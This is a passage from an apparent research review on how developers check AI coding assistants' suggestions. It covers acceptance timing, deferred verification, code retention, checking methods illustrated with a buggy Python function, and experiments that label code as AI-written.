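Acceptance rates also depend on when suggestions appear. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) gave researchers and developers at a university an assistant that at first made a suggestion after every keystroke. Its nine regular users accepted 4.9% of the suggestions. When the assistant waited for a pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, they accepted 15.4%, and with a delay that adapted to their recent behaviour they accepted 18.6%. The phases ran one after another with a few volunteers, so other things may have changed too, but chance alone is unlikely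 to explain a threefold rise.

Al Awad and colleagues treated any rejection within 0.3 seconds as "blind", meaning that the developer had not read the suggestion. Blind rejections fell from 8.7% of all rejections to 0.36%. This drop explains little of the rise in acceptance, because leaving blind rejections out of the first phase would raise that phase's acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Most of the other suggestions in that phase stayed on screen a little longer but still went unused, and the log doesn't show how many of them the developers read.

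Google found a related effect in a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it. The tool used to hide its suggestion as soon as the developer scrolled away or moved the cursor. Keeping it visible for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%, according to *Smart Paste* (2025). Many developers had apparently wanted the suggestion but didn't have time to act on it.

In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams count how many suggestions each user accepts, explicitly dismisses or ignores, and how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and five minutes. They report the results as changes between versions. In one test with the model held constant, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.4%. Separating "dismissed" from "ignored" is an improvement because a developer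 has to notice a suggestion to dismiss it. But "ignored" still covers both suggestions that the developer read and left alone and suggestions that the developer never saw.

### Why a fast acceptance is ambiguous

Suppose `return total / count` appears in grey and the developer presses tab 0.4 seconds later. They may have accepted it unread, out of habit or trust. They may have recognised the line they were about to type, as happens in what *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) calls acceleration. Or they may have accepted the line to read it, since accepted text stays in the file and can be edited and run.

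The log entries that follow an acceptance don't show why the developer accepted the suggestion. A developer who trusted it blindly and one who recognised it would both go straight on to the next line. Someone who accepted the code in order to read it would probably pause, but people also pause to plan what comes next.

Recent versions of Copilot make fast acceptances more common because one response can contain several related edits, and the editor can show the second as soon as the developer accepts the first. The team gives the example of renaming a parameter from `fish` to `food` in four places across two files. After checking the first edit, a developer can reasonably press tab to accept the other three in a couple of seconds. Accepting unrelated edits that quickly would be risky, but it would look the same in a log that stored only times and acceptances.

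Published data on how long programmers take to accept a suggestion are limited. Al Awad and colleagues logged the time of every decision but report no distribution for acceptances. Hutchison and colleagues found that participants accepted 18.4 suggestions on average, of which only 1.3 met the study's definition of a slow acceptance. The fullest figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar's team that used an early version of Copilot. Programmers took 6.11 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, with a standard deviation of 15.5 seconds, so a few very long intervals pulled up the average. The median was 1.99 seconds when programmers accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it.

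Response time can set an upper limit on how much someone read before accepting a suggestion. In the data from Ziegler and colleagues, an accepted suggestion had about 51 characters on average, or perhaps 19 tokens of ordinary code. Reading that much takes four to six seconds at the comfortable pace that Su and colleagues used. Experienced developers can be quicker, especially with code they expect, so accepting a single line after two seconds doesn't show whether they read it. But a developer who accepts a ten-line function after two seconds can't have read it all first. Researchers can identify such cases if the log stores each suggestion's length and response time, although the developer may still have read the function later.

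## Checking that happens after acceptance

Developers sometimes accept a suggestion without fully checking it because they plan to check it later, which is called deferred verification. The most detailed evidence on it comes from *Reading Between the Lines*, in which 21 programmers at Microsoft replayed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing between Copilot events.

### How the programmers labelled their sessions

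Each programmer worked on one of eight tasks, such as filling gaps in a dataset, writing tests or adding methods to an existing class. The researchers designed the tasks to fit into 20 minutes, and participants took 12.2 minutes on average. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot. The August 2022 version showed them 1,024 suggestions in total, and they accepted 34%.

Right after the task, each participant watched a recording of their screen in segments and gave each segment one of 12 labels. A new segment began whenever Copilot logged an event, such as a suggestion appearing or the programmer accepting it. Participants labeled 3,137 segments, or about 149 each, so the average segment lasted around five seconds.

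| Activity | Share of session time |
|---|---|
| Thinking about or verifying a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Writing new functionality | 14.1% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% |
| Writing a prompt for Copilot | 11.6% |
| Debugging or testing | 11.3% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.9% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% |
| Editing their own code | 4.3% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
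| Deferring thought for later | 1.4% |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% |
| Not thinking | 0.01% |

Verification took more time than any other activity, nearly three minutes or 22.4% of an average session. People varied a lot, though, and it was the longest activity for only six of the 21. The label covers both suggestions on display and suggestions already in the file, so the figure includes checking before and after acceptance. Deferral takes little time because it covers only the few seconds before the programmer presses tab.

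### Why accept code before checking it?

In the paper's main example, Copilot writes a Python class for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It suggests one line at a time, and some lines make sense only with code that hasn't been written yet.

| Copilot suggests | Why the programmer can't fully check it yet |
|---|---|
| `self.theta_history = [` | The list is still open, so the statement is incomplete |
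| `self.cost()`, four acceptances later | The class has no method called `cost` yet |
| The `cost` method, three acceptances later | Its formula calls `hypothesis()`, which is also missing |

A programmer who verified each line before accepting it would get stuck at the first one, so it is more practical to press tab several times and then judge the result as a whole.

The example also shows why that later check matters. Further up in the class, the line `self.cost = []` makes `cost` an empty list, so `self.cost()` tries to call the list instead of the method, and Python stops with an error. Each line looks reasonable by itself, and a programmer would notice the conflict only by reading the lines together or running them.

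Programmers also defer checking because accepted code has its keywords and names highlighted in colour, and is easier to read than grey text. The researchers found no clear difference in length between deferred suggestions, which averaged 76 characters, and those that programmers checked before accepting, which averaged 69. They had expected programmers to defer longer suggestions more often.

Participants labelled 61 segments as deferral. They accepted about 348 suggestions altogether, so they put off checking roughly one in six.

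### The corrected verification time

Programmers took an average of 3.25 seconds (median 1.99) to accept a deferred suggestion after it was displayed. In 53.2% of cases, they verified the suggestion immediately after accepting it, which took another 22.5 seconds on average. *Reading Between the Lines* adds this verification time to the time before acceptance.

Suppose Copilot shows `self.cost()` and the programmer accepts it after 3 seconds, then studies the code for 22 seconds before the next suggestion appears. A log would show a response time of 3 seconds, but the corrected verification time is 25 seconds. If the programmer had immediately moved on to something else, both figures would be 3 seconds. The following calculation applies the correction to the study's averages, assuming that both groups took equally long to accept.

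| | Verified at once | Not verified at once |
|---|---|---|
| Display to acceptance | 3.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Verification straight afterwards | 22.5 s | 0 s |
| Corrected time | 25.75 s | 3.25 s |
| Share of deferred suggestions | 53.2% | 46.8% |

The weighted average is 15.2 seconds, which matches the 15.21 seconds the researchers report, and the median rises from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Response time therefore leaves out almost four-fifths of the time programmers spent on these suggestions.

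But about half of deferred suggestions received something like 26 seconds and the rest about three, so 15 seconds is not typical. At the comfortable reading pace that Su and colleagues used, 76 characters of code would take roughly six to ten seconds to read. Programmers who came back at once, and so spent about 26 seconds, had time to read the suggestion at least twice, or to read it along with the surrounding lines. For the others, the recorded time was too short for one full reading at that pace.

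Programmers also returned to 19% of the suggestions they had verified before accepting. These returns raised the average verification time for this group of suggestions from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds, so they must have averaged about 16 seconds each. Evidently, programmers sometimes check a suggestion again after accepting it, even when they consider their earlier check a real one.

### What happened to the other deferred suggestions

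In about 29 of the 61 cases, the programmer did not verify the code right away. The researchers say that deferring verification often causes problems for the programmer later, but the data don't show whether it did in these cases.

The labelling rules may explain some of the missing checks. If a programmer read the new code for ten seconds and then typed the next line within the same segment, the rules required a typing label, so the reading wasn't counted. A programmer who ran the program to see whether the suggestion worked would have chosen the label "debugging or testing". In the logistic regression example, someone might accept seven lines in a row and check them all at the end. Unless the researchers merged such runs before counting, only the last line would count as verified immediately.

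Programmers later edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.53 if they had deferred checking it and 0.18 if they had verified it first. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that deferred code was often unfinished or wrong, and that programmers went back to much of it.

Programmers verified 53% of deferred suggestions at once and edited 53%, but the published figures don't show how far these two groups overlap. If they are identical, 47% of deferred suggestions received neither an immediate check nor an edit. If they overlap as little as possible, every deferred suggestion received at least one of the two. An edit doesn't prove that the programmer checked the code, because a programmer may accept a suggestion as a template, intending to change one name in it.

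The longest session lasted 20.8 minutes, so the study could not capture a check that came an hour later or during a colleague's review.

### How reliable are the labels?

By definition, a programmer who defers plans to verify the suggestion later, and only the participants could report whether they had such a plan. None of the 12 labels describes accepting a suggestion with no plan to check it. "Not thinking" comes closest, but its definition includes being away from the keyboard, and participants almost never used it. They may well have used the more flattering label, "deferring thought for later", for careless acceptances.

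Hindsight could have influenced the labels too, because participants knew how the session had gone when they labelled it. Someone who remembered rewriting a suggestion a minute after accepting it might have labelled it as deferred for that reason. The labelling itself would then make edits more common among deferred suggestions and account for part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.18.

The researchers tried to limit memory errors by having people label their sessions within minutes of finishing. Participants could also answer "I don't know", which they did 353 times, mostly because the video was unclear. Two people gave 244 of those answers. Still, it is a lot to ask anyone to recall their thoughts in each of 149 segments.

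Later work has had the same difficulty. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, adapted the labelling tool for a study of 76 developers. Participants chose their own intervals, about 20 in a 25-minute task, and labelled intention separately from action. Of the 20 people who gave feedback on the final set of labels, 15 strongly agreed with it. The other five were unsure because they had sometimes found their own intentions hard to identify. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes combining ten of the original 12 labels, including the one for deferral, with physiological measurements. The measurements might show whether someone was making a mental effort after accepting a suggestion, but could hardly show what they planned to do later.

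### Delayed checking in newer studies

Current versions of Copilot make it easy to accept first and check later. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an "accept-and-revert workflow", in which the developer applies a suggestion with one action and presses "Undo" if it turns out to be wrong. Developers accept inline suggestions with the tab key and larger changes, which can span many lines or files, with a "Keep" button. The larger the change, the less likely the developer is to have read all of it before pressing the button.

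*Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) measured review time before and after acceptance separately for 16 blind and low-vision programmers, who used Copilot on tasks lasting about an hour. On average, participants spent 2.61 minutes reviewing suggestions in the editor before accepting them and 2.47 minutes after, so nearly half of the review in the editor came after acceptance. They spent over six more minutes reviewing Copilot's output elsewhere, such as in the chat panel or a plain-text view.

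Researchers can observe reading more directly in screen reader users than in most developers, because screen reader users generally have to move to a line to hear it, and the recordings showed their key presses. But reviewing code by ear is slow, so their review times can't be applied to sighted developers. The finding that people review code after accepting it as well as before is more likely to apply to both groups.

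Two large log studies show how soon developers change accepted code. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, analysed four weeks of logs from early 2025 for a Google tool that rewrites selected code according to a typed instruction. Within ten minutes of accepting a change, developers' next action in the same code was deleting something in 32.9% of cases, typing in 28.7% and sending the tool another request in 11.9%. After rejecting a change, developers deleted something next in only 20.1% of cases.

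This fits a pattern where developers accept a change and then trim it. However, the analysis includes only cases where another action followed in the same place within ten minutes, so it doesn't show that developers edited 60% of all accepted changes. Nam and colleagues also point out that they can't reliably determine a developer's intent from logs.

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed accepted code for longer. Their VS Code extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. They traced 5,831 completions that 1,141 developers accepted from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Most editing happened within 15 minutes of acceptance, and developers abandoned 31% of the completions in that time. In 21% of cases, the first edit removed the completion.

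Developers who removed a completion did so 23.6 minutes after accepting it, on average. Fixes to code quality, such as a missing bracket, came after 28.3 minutes, and changes to names or values after 49.3 minutes. A few very late edits probably raise these averages, since the longest history in the dataset covers 283 days. Liang and colleagues infer that developers first decide whether to keep the code and then adapt it. If so, many developers accept code before deciding whether to keep it.

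The average removal came later than the end of even the longest session in *Reading Between the Lines*, so some checks missing from that study could have happened after recording stopped. The 31% figure may not hold for accepted code in general, because the researchers started with 4,110 developers and kept only completions that their software could trace through later versions of the file.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) covers an even longer period. Deletions in the editor rose by about 102 a month for developers who used AI and by 7.6 for those who did not. AI users may be accepting more code and then deleting it, but the counts include deletions of code that the developers wrote themselves.

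### How much accepted code survives

Because deferral inflates acceptance rates, *Reading Between the Lines* recommends measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had already tracked accepted code this way. Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, instead compared accepted code with the program each person handed in.

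The researchers gave ten computer science students Amazon's assistant CodeWhisperer and six Python tasks, in three pairs of increasing difficulty. The CodeWatcher plugin logged every insertion. (An earlier phase, with screen recordings of another ten students, had helped the researchers design the plugin.) They then picked out the insertions that probably came from CodeWhisperer and looked for each inserted line in the student's final file.

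| Pair of tasks | Generated lines of code inserted | Found in the final file | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python | 613 | 237 | 39% |
| Handling files | 452 | 260 | 58% |
| Working with folders | 487 | 314 | About 65% |

Retention of generated comments rose from 38% to 58% and then 88%. Javahar and colleagues suggest that students accepted more help as the tasks became harder, and that they came to trust the tool as they got used to it. The design can't separate these explanations, because difficulty and experience increased together.

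The rise may also have a simpler explanation, since different students produced most of the data in each pair of tasks. One student made 26% of the generated insertions in the first pair and 41% in the second, but has none on record in the third. Two others made just over half of the insertions in the third pair, though one had made about 1% in the first and the other has none on record in the second. If these students differed in how much they usually kept, the overall rate would change even if nobody's habits did. The researchers acknowledge that the logger may also have failed for some students, and one student has the same eleven activity counts in the second and third pairs, which looks like a copying mistake.

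Even a perfectly measured retention rate would not show how much code the students had read. One task was to delete the first and last columns of a table of comma-separated text. Suppose CodeWhisperer suggests a line that splits each row at every comma, which will fail on the first row where a company name contains a comma. The student accepts it, runs the program, sees the right columns and hands it in. The line counts as fully retained, although the student may never have read it.

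This way of working seems to be common. Wu and colleagues report that participants with AI often pasted generated code, ran it and moved on if it worked, without taking any specific action to understand it. In a study that measured only retention, their code would look the same as code someone read line by line and approved.

Retention can also make careful readers look dissatisfied. If a student reads a line, approves of it and renames one variable, the line no longer counts as retained. Students also delete lines without finding fault with them. Javahar and colleagues think students used some generated comments as instructions to CodeWhisperer and deleted them once they had the code they wanted.

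A higher retention rate could mean better suggestions, more trust or less checking. Survival figures for agent-written code, which a later section covers, have the same problem, because defective code counts as having survived until someone finds the defect. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers accepted code that looked right and discovered its defects only later.

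## Reading, running, editing and rewriting as ways to check

Developers can check AI-written code in several ways, before or after they accept it, and each misses some kinds of error. In the invented example below, a developer writes the comment in the first line and an assistant writes the rest.

```python
# Average of a student's exam scores. Missing scores are None.
def exam_average(student):
    scores = load_scores(student)
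    total = 0
    count = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s:
            total += s
            count += 1
    return total / count
```

The function has three faults. Python treats 0 as false, so `if s` skips scores of zero as well as missing ones. A student who scored 0, 80 and 100 gets an average of 90 when it should be 60. The function `load_scores`, defined in another file, returns practice tests along with exams. For a student with no scores, the last line divides by zero and the program stops. The table shows whether each way of checking would expose or remove each fault.

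| Way of checking | Zeros left out | Practice tests counted | Crash when there are no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming for the expected shape | No | No | No |
| Reading line by line | If the reader knows how Python treats 0 | No | If the reader asks whether `count` can be 0 |
| Tracing definitions | No | Yes | No |
| Running it for one typical student | No | If the developer knows the right average | No |
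| Stepping through with a debugger | If the chosen student has a zero | If the list of scores looks too long | If the chosen student has no scores |
| Editing | If the edit changes that test | If the edit changes where the scores come from | If the edit handles that case |
| Deleting and rewriting | Probably | Not if the new version calls `load_scores` | If the developer thinks of it |

How developers check generated code depends largely on what they want from the assistant. The best-known account is still *Grounded Copilot*. Barke and colleagues watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and five from industry, work with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the published plan for a new study, calls *Grounded Copilot* the closest earlier work and notes that the field still has no theory of how developers evaluate such code.

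### Skimming for the expected shape

In acceleration, the programmers already knew what they wanted to write, and they checked suggestions by looking for a function name, keyword or control structure they expected, which Barke and colleagues call "pattern matching". One participant who wanted a recursive solution rejected a loop at once. Another rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds and explained that the closer a suggestion was to what they had in mind, the more they trusted it.

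A developer who skimmed `exam_average` like this would find a loop, a running total and a division, all in the right order. They would notice if the function returned the total by mistake, but they would miss all three faults. Barke and colleagues compare the habit with 1987 research in which programmers who briefly saw short pieces of code answered questions about control flow (the order in which steps run) better than questions about what happens to the data. The missing zeros are a data fault, since the loop runs correctly.

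Developers who skim generated code can still check it afterwards. One participant accepted a call to `handshake()`, looked for a function of that name, found none and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing their train of thought.

It also depends on the developer understanding the task correctly. In *The Widening Gap*, the eye-tracking study of 21 beginners, the exercise was to read a series of numbers and report whether more were positive or negative. One student had just named three suitable variables when Copilot suggested a loop. The student read it carefully, looked back at the exercise, accepted the loop and finished in five minutes. Another student misunderstood the exercise and set out to count even and odd numbers. Copilot suggested long blocks of code that fitted this plan. The student accepted them and noticed the mistake only after rereading the exercise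 at least five times.

Students who had difficulties of this kind accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 25% for the others, and later reworked or removed more of what they had accepted.

### Reading closely and tracing definitions

Participants in *Grounded Copilot* read the code line by line, looked up documentation and compared alternatives when they were in exploration mode, unsure how to proceed. Together they spent 249 minutes interacting with Copilot in this mode and 105 minutes in acceleration mode. Those who used the programming language professionally spent more of their time in acceleration.

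Close reading can reveal the missing zeros in `exam_average`, but only to someone who knows how Python treats 0. People often explore because they don't know a language or library well, so they may read most carefully when they are least able to judge the code.

Some participants sought reassurance by looking for code that recurred across suggestions. Copilot could show up to ten alternatives, and one participant, who had never used Python's networking library, felt "pretty confident" about a method after seeing it in several of them. But the alternatives all came from one model and could share a mistake. For example, `if s` is a common Python shortcut, so it could easily appear in most of ten versions of `exam_average`.

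Beginners find close reading especially hard. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, observed 19 students using Copilot for the first time, on a C++ exercise based on Minesweeper. Most tried to read each suggestion as it appeared, and one said decoding the code took up most of their time. At least once each, 13 students deleted code they had just accepted, without changing it first. The researchers suggest that these students had accepted the code without reviewing it carefully.

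Some students typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing tab. This makes them go through all of the code, but they can still copy it without understanding it. A usage log could also record the suggestion as rejected. One student in *The Widening Gap* used Copilot's suggestions only by typing them out, and said afterwards that they had not used Copilot.

Chat answers often include an explanation, which could make the code easier to check. Some students in that study skipped the explanation. One asked ChatGPT what was wrong with their program and received four helpful points, but the gaze recording shows they looked straight at the corrected code. Another, who had asked for instructions without the full answer, started on the first of six steps, then scrolled down to the code and copied it.

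Reading `exam_average` alone would not reveal that `load_scores` includes practice tests, because nothing in its name suggests it. The developer has to open the definition of `load_scores` or read its documentation. One Rust programmer in *Grounded Copilot* did this by hovering over variable and function names. Tracing definitions is useful where generated code uses other code in the project, because the assistant may have guessed what an existing function does from its name.

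### Running the program

Barke and colleagues were somewhat surprised that running code took a larger share of checking time in acceleration than in exploration. One reason for the difference is that code written during exploration is often too incomplete to run, a limit that *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* also describes. Another is that line-by-line reading takes up so much of the time there.

Participants also seemed to run code more when the result was easy to see. They spent the most time running code in a task that ended with a plot, and less in a puzzle the researchers had chosen because it came with a test case.

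Crashes are the easiest errors to find by running a program, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. If they try `exam_average` on a student with no scores, Python stops and shows the line where it failed. If they try it on the student with 0, 80 and 100, it prints 90, which looks plausible. To notice the error, the developer has to work out the expected result separately.

Developers also tend to choose inputs that fit their own understanding of the task. One student in *The Widening Gap* accepted a line from Copilot that declared five numbered variables, then deleted the fifth because the sample input contained four numbers. The exercise allowed any amount of numbers, but the student wrote a program for exactly four. After trying it on the sample cases, the student thought it was finished and submitted it. It passed one of 25 tests.

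In languages with strict types, some programmers use the editor for part of the checking. A type checker reports errors, such as a misspelled function name or text where a number belongs, without running the program. One participant in *Grounded Copilot* relied on such a tool for Rust and never ran their code. A type checker for Python would probably not flag the three faults in `exam_average`, because they all concern what the values mean.

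A debugger pauses the program and shows the value of each variable. A developer who stepped through the function for the student with a zero would see Python skip the two lines that add the score. They might also notice that the list holds five scores when the student took three exams. But they would still have to pick a student whose scores trigger the fault.

Seeing a failure is also much easier than finding its cause. In one session that Barke and colleagues observed, Copilot had written code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time adding code to flush the file, which forces pending output to disk but was unrelated to the error, and never completed the task.

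### Editing and rewriting

Developers who find a fault can repair the code or throw it away. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, had 24 people, nearly all students, complete one Python task with Copilot and another with the editor's ordinary autocomplete. Twelve tried to repair faulty code from Copilot, though five of them would do so only when it was easy to read. Seven said they would rewrite faulty code without trying to repair it.

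Developers who try to repair generated code can end up sticking with a poor approach. One participant needed to extract the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. Web pages are too irregular for this to work well, and a tool that reads their structure would have been better. The participant kept Copilot's approach and had still not fixed the pattern after 20 minutes. Five participants failed a task with Copilot and two with autocomplete, too small a difference to show that Copilot was to blame overall. But Vaithilingam and colleagues traced three of the five failures to suggestions that participants recognised as wrong but could not repair in time.

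A repair can also leave other faults in place. Suppose a developer sees `exam_average` crash and adds a line that returns 0 when `count` is 0. This stops the crash, but a student who took no exams now has the same average as one who scored 0 on all of them. The function also still leaves out zeros and counts practice tests.

How much programmers will edit a suggestion depends on their goal. In acceleration, programmers in *Grounded Copilot* quickly rejected suggestions that needed more than a small, obvious repair. In exploration, they often accepted code in order to change it. One accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify, and another accepted 15 lines, then deleted most of the content and kept only the structure. Trimming code like this can leave pieces behind. In one of the livestreamed programming sessions that Barke and colleagues also studied, a developer was baffled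 by a bug caused by a leftover part of a suggestion.

Beginners can get stuck in a cycle of accepting, adapting and deleting code, which Prather and colleagues call "drifting". They saw students adapt incorrect suggestions and end up further from a solution. Drifting could look like diligent checking in an editor log because it involves many edits and deletions.

Deleting code requires much less understanding than repairing it. One participant in *Expectation vs. Experience* threw out a whole function because they did not understand several parts of it and so could not debug it. Rewriting `exam_average` would probably restore the zeros, because a developer working from the comment would likely test for `None`. But if the new version also calls `load_scores`, it will still count the practice tests.

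### What developers report doing in 2025 and 2026

Laboratory studies can show how people check code, but not how common each method is in ordinary work. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts collected in July and August 2025 from scientists who program. Most of the scientists used ChatGPT, and each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

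| Way of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Using a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

About half of the accounts mention only one method. The percentages are low partly because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people explicitly wrote. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot did not count as having run the code, although they must have run it. People may also have read code without mentioning it. Even so, these scientists probably relied more on results than on reading. This is risky in research, where people often write code because they don't know the answer yet.

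The methods the scientists reported varied little with programming experience and were not reliably associated with confidence in their own evaluation. By contrast, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* cites research in which junior developers accepted code that passed superficial checks, while senior developers emphasised small changes, tests and manual verification. Both findings about experience could be right, since "running the code" can describe a beginner waiting for an error message or an expert trying carefully chosen inputs.

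One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* read through the workflow, function calls and parameters before running anything, while another called testing "the main thing". Several interviewees said they review code less strictly when it is for internal or experimental use. By developers' own account, reading remains common for larger changes too. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspect the diffs of agent-written code.

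### Searching for twelve planted errors

In a 2024 laboratory study, Tang and colleagues measured how people combine these methods. Most of the 28 participants were students. Twelve had just completed an introductory Java course, and 20 had never used Copilot.

The researchers prepared three small Java projects: a puzzle about finding the cheapest path through a grid, a calculator with buttons, and a program for managing a zoo. They wrote prompts that led Copilot to produce faulty code and left 12 errors for participants to find and fix. Participants had 20 minutes for each project and could use Copilot but not the internet.

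Some errors were easy to recognise by reading the code. In the zoo program, Copilot gave lions feathers when it should have set their fur colour. In the path puzzle, it wrote the sample answers directly into the program. Code like that can print the right result for the sample and fail on every other input, so a developer who runs only the sample may never notice the error.

To find common strategies, Tang and colleagues sorted the gaze and log data into 11 behaviours, such as reading code, scrolling and running the program. The table lists the two most common five-step sequences, then the most common ones that included a program run, Copilot or the debugger.

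| Sequence | Count |
|---|---|
| Code → scroll → code → scroll → code | 1,451 |
| Code → comment → code → comment → code | 405 |
| Run → code → scroll → code → scroll | 58 |
| Code → type → code → Copilot → code | 35 |
| Code → scroll → code → debugger → code | 20 |

Reading dominates the counts partly because people can move their eyes many times between two program runs. A long stretch of reading and scrolling may also be counted several times. Still, the difference is large. Participants read code, scrolled and read again 3,086 times. They then scrolled once more in 1,907 of those cases and turned to the debugger in 29.

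Participants ran the program 7.48 times per task on average and used the debugger 2.36 times. The debugger count includes actions such as setting a breakpoint (a line where the program should pause) or moving forward one step, so they probably started it less often. Tang and colleagues suggest that participants did not know the debugger well, and many preferred to add print statements and rerun the program. Participants jumped to a definition or searched for uses of a name only 1.81 times per task.

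The best method also depends on the error. Participants in the nine-person pilot by Tang and colleagues found the debugger more useful for the path puzzle and error messages from running the program more useful for the calculator. The hardest part of the puzzle, which contained three errors, had a success rate of only 25% after an average of nearly 12 minutes, while everyone repaired the lion code.

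Participants probably switched often between code and comments to compare what Copilot wrote with what it had been asked to do, because most of the comments were the prompts. Someone reading `exam_average` who looked back at the words "exam scores" might likewise wonder which scores `load_scores` returns. Tang and colleagues present this switching as a difference from how developers check human-written code, but the study can't show that difference because every participant worked on Copilot's code.

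One participant rewrote the calculator's layout from scratch, and another said that next time they might delete the path code instead of spending so long on its details. People also abandon human-written code when it is bad enough. During repairs, participants generated 363 characters per task with Copilot and typed 131, so much of the repaired code also needed checking.

### Telling developers that Copilot wrote the code

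Tang and colleagues told half of the participants, chosen at random, that Copilot had written the code. They told the other 14 nothing about its origin, and 11 of them said in the interview afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote it. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if telling participants about Copilot had no effect.

| Measure | Informed | Uninformed | p-value |
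|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors repaired | 0.577 | 0.446 | 0.042 |
| Fixation time per task | 254.3 s | 206.7 s | 0.050 |
| Time reading the instructions | 48.6 s | 67.4 s | 0.029 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Clipboard actions per task | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
| Saccade time per task | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 0.076 |
| Tracing actions per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.493 s | 0.438 s | 0.090 |
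| Copilot actions per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

The informed group did better on eight of the 12 errors, equally well on three and worse on one. Their fixation time was 23% longer, and they seem to have searched the code more actively, since they traced definitions more often. Tang and colleagues conclude that labelling AI-written code could help developers check it. Later experiments have tested this idea with different labels.

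The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Of the paper's roughly 24 comparisons between the groups, five have p-values of 0.05 or less and another five fall between 0.05 and 0.10. Chance alone would put only about two below 0.10, but many of the measures overlap, so the ten results are not independent. For example, someone who looks at code for longer will usually have more fixation time and report more effort.

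The p-values may also be too low, because the tests probably treated sessions by the same person as independent. With 14 people in each group, a few unusually skilled participants could account for much of the difference in repairs. Some sessions also seem to be missing. Each group should have had 42, but the average numbers of actions give whole-number totals only if they cover 33 sessions from informed participants and 37 from uninformed ones.

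Even if the information did help, closer reading may not be the reason. The informed group used Copilot nearly twice as often, so some of their extra repairs may have come from Copilot.

It is also unclear whether informed participants gave relatively more attention to the code or to the comments. The paper reports a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments for informed participants than for uninformed ones (0.233 against 0.179, p = 0.093), yet concludes that informed participants focused more on the comments. These ratios would mean that both groups spent over four times as long on comments as on code, which is hard to reconcile with how often they read code in the recorded sequences. The numbers would make more sense as ratios of time on comments to time on code, with informed participants spending about 14 seconds on comments for every minute on code and uninformed participants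 about 11 seconds.

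## Whether an AI label changes how code is read

Tang and colleagues' participants looked at code longer when they knew Copilot had written it, but the study's two groups had 14 people each. Other researchers have tested for the same effect with a provenance label, a notice naming an AI or a person as the code's author.

Label experiments show every reader the same code. The researcher tells one group that an AI wrote a piece of code and the other that a person did, then swaps the labels for the next piece so that every reader sees both. If readers look longer at code with the AI label, the code itself can't be the reason. It could be if one group read an AI's code and the other read a person's, because the two pieces would also differ in length, style and faults, and any of these could change how long people look.

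The method can't show how people react to the features of real AI-written code, and it works only if participants notice the label and believe it.

### Machine labels in 2020

The first eye-tracking experiments on authorship labels predate Copilot. The machine author in them was an automated program repair tool, which generates fixes for bugs in existing code. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to review six bug fixes for jFreeChart, a large Java project for drawing charts. Each student saw three of the fixes, chosen at random, credited to a repair tool called jGenProg and the other three to an invented programmer, David Gilbert. The students had up to ten minutes per fix and could open the whole project, including its tests.

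| Average per fix | Machine label | Human label | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 52% | 0.7 |
| Time spent | 348 s | 350 s | 0.7 |
| Number of fixations | 353 | 339 | 0.8 |
| Average length of a fixation | 254 ms | 232 ms | 0.3 |
| Average saccade length | 101.6 pixels | 103.5 pixels | 0.6 |

The table shows no clear differences between the labels. Each label appeared on about 30 reviews, so the gap in acceptance amounts to two or three fixes. However, the students spent more time on the repaired class and its methods when a fix was labelled as a person's, and more on the tests when it was labelled as the tool's. Repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the underlying problem, which would be a good reason to examine the tests. The students also rated machine-labelled fixes as less readable, which may be why they turned to the tests.

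The evidence for this shift is weak. Bertram and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 for the overall pattern, but with five areas of interest, their published test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.07 or more.

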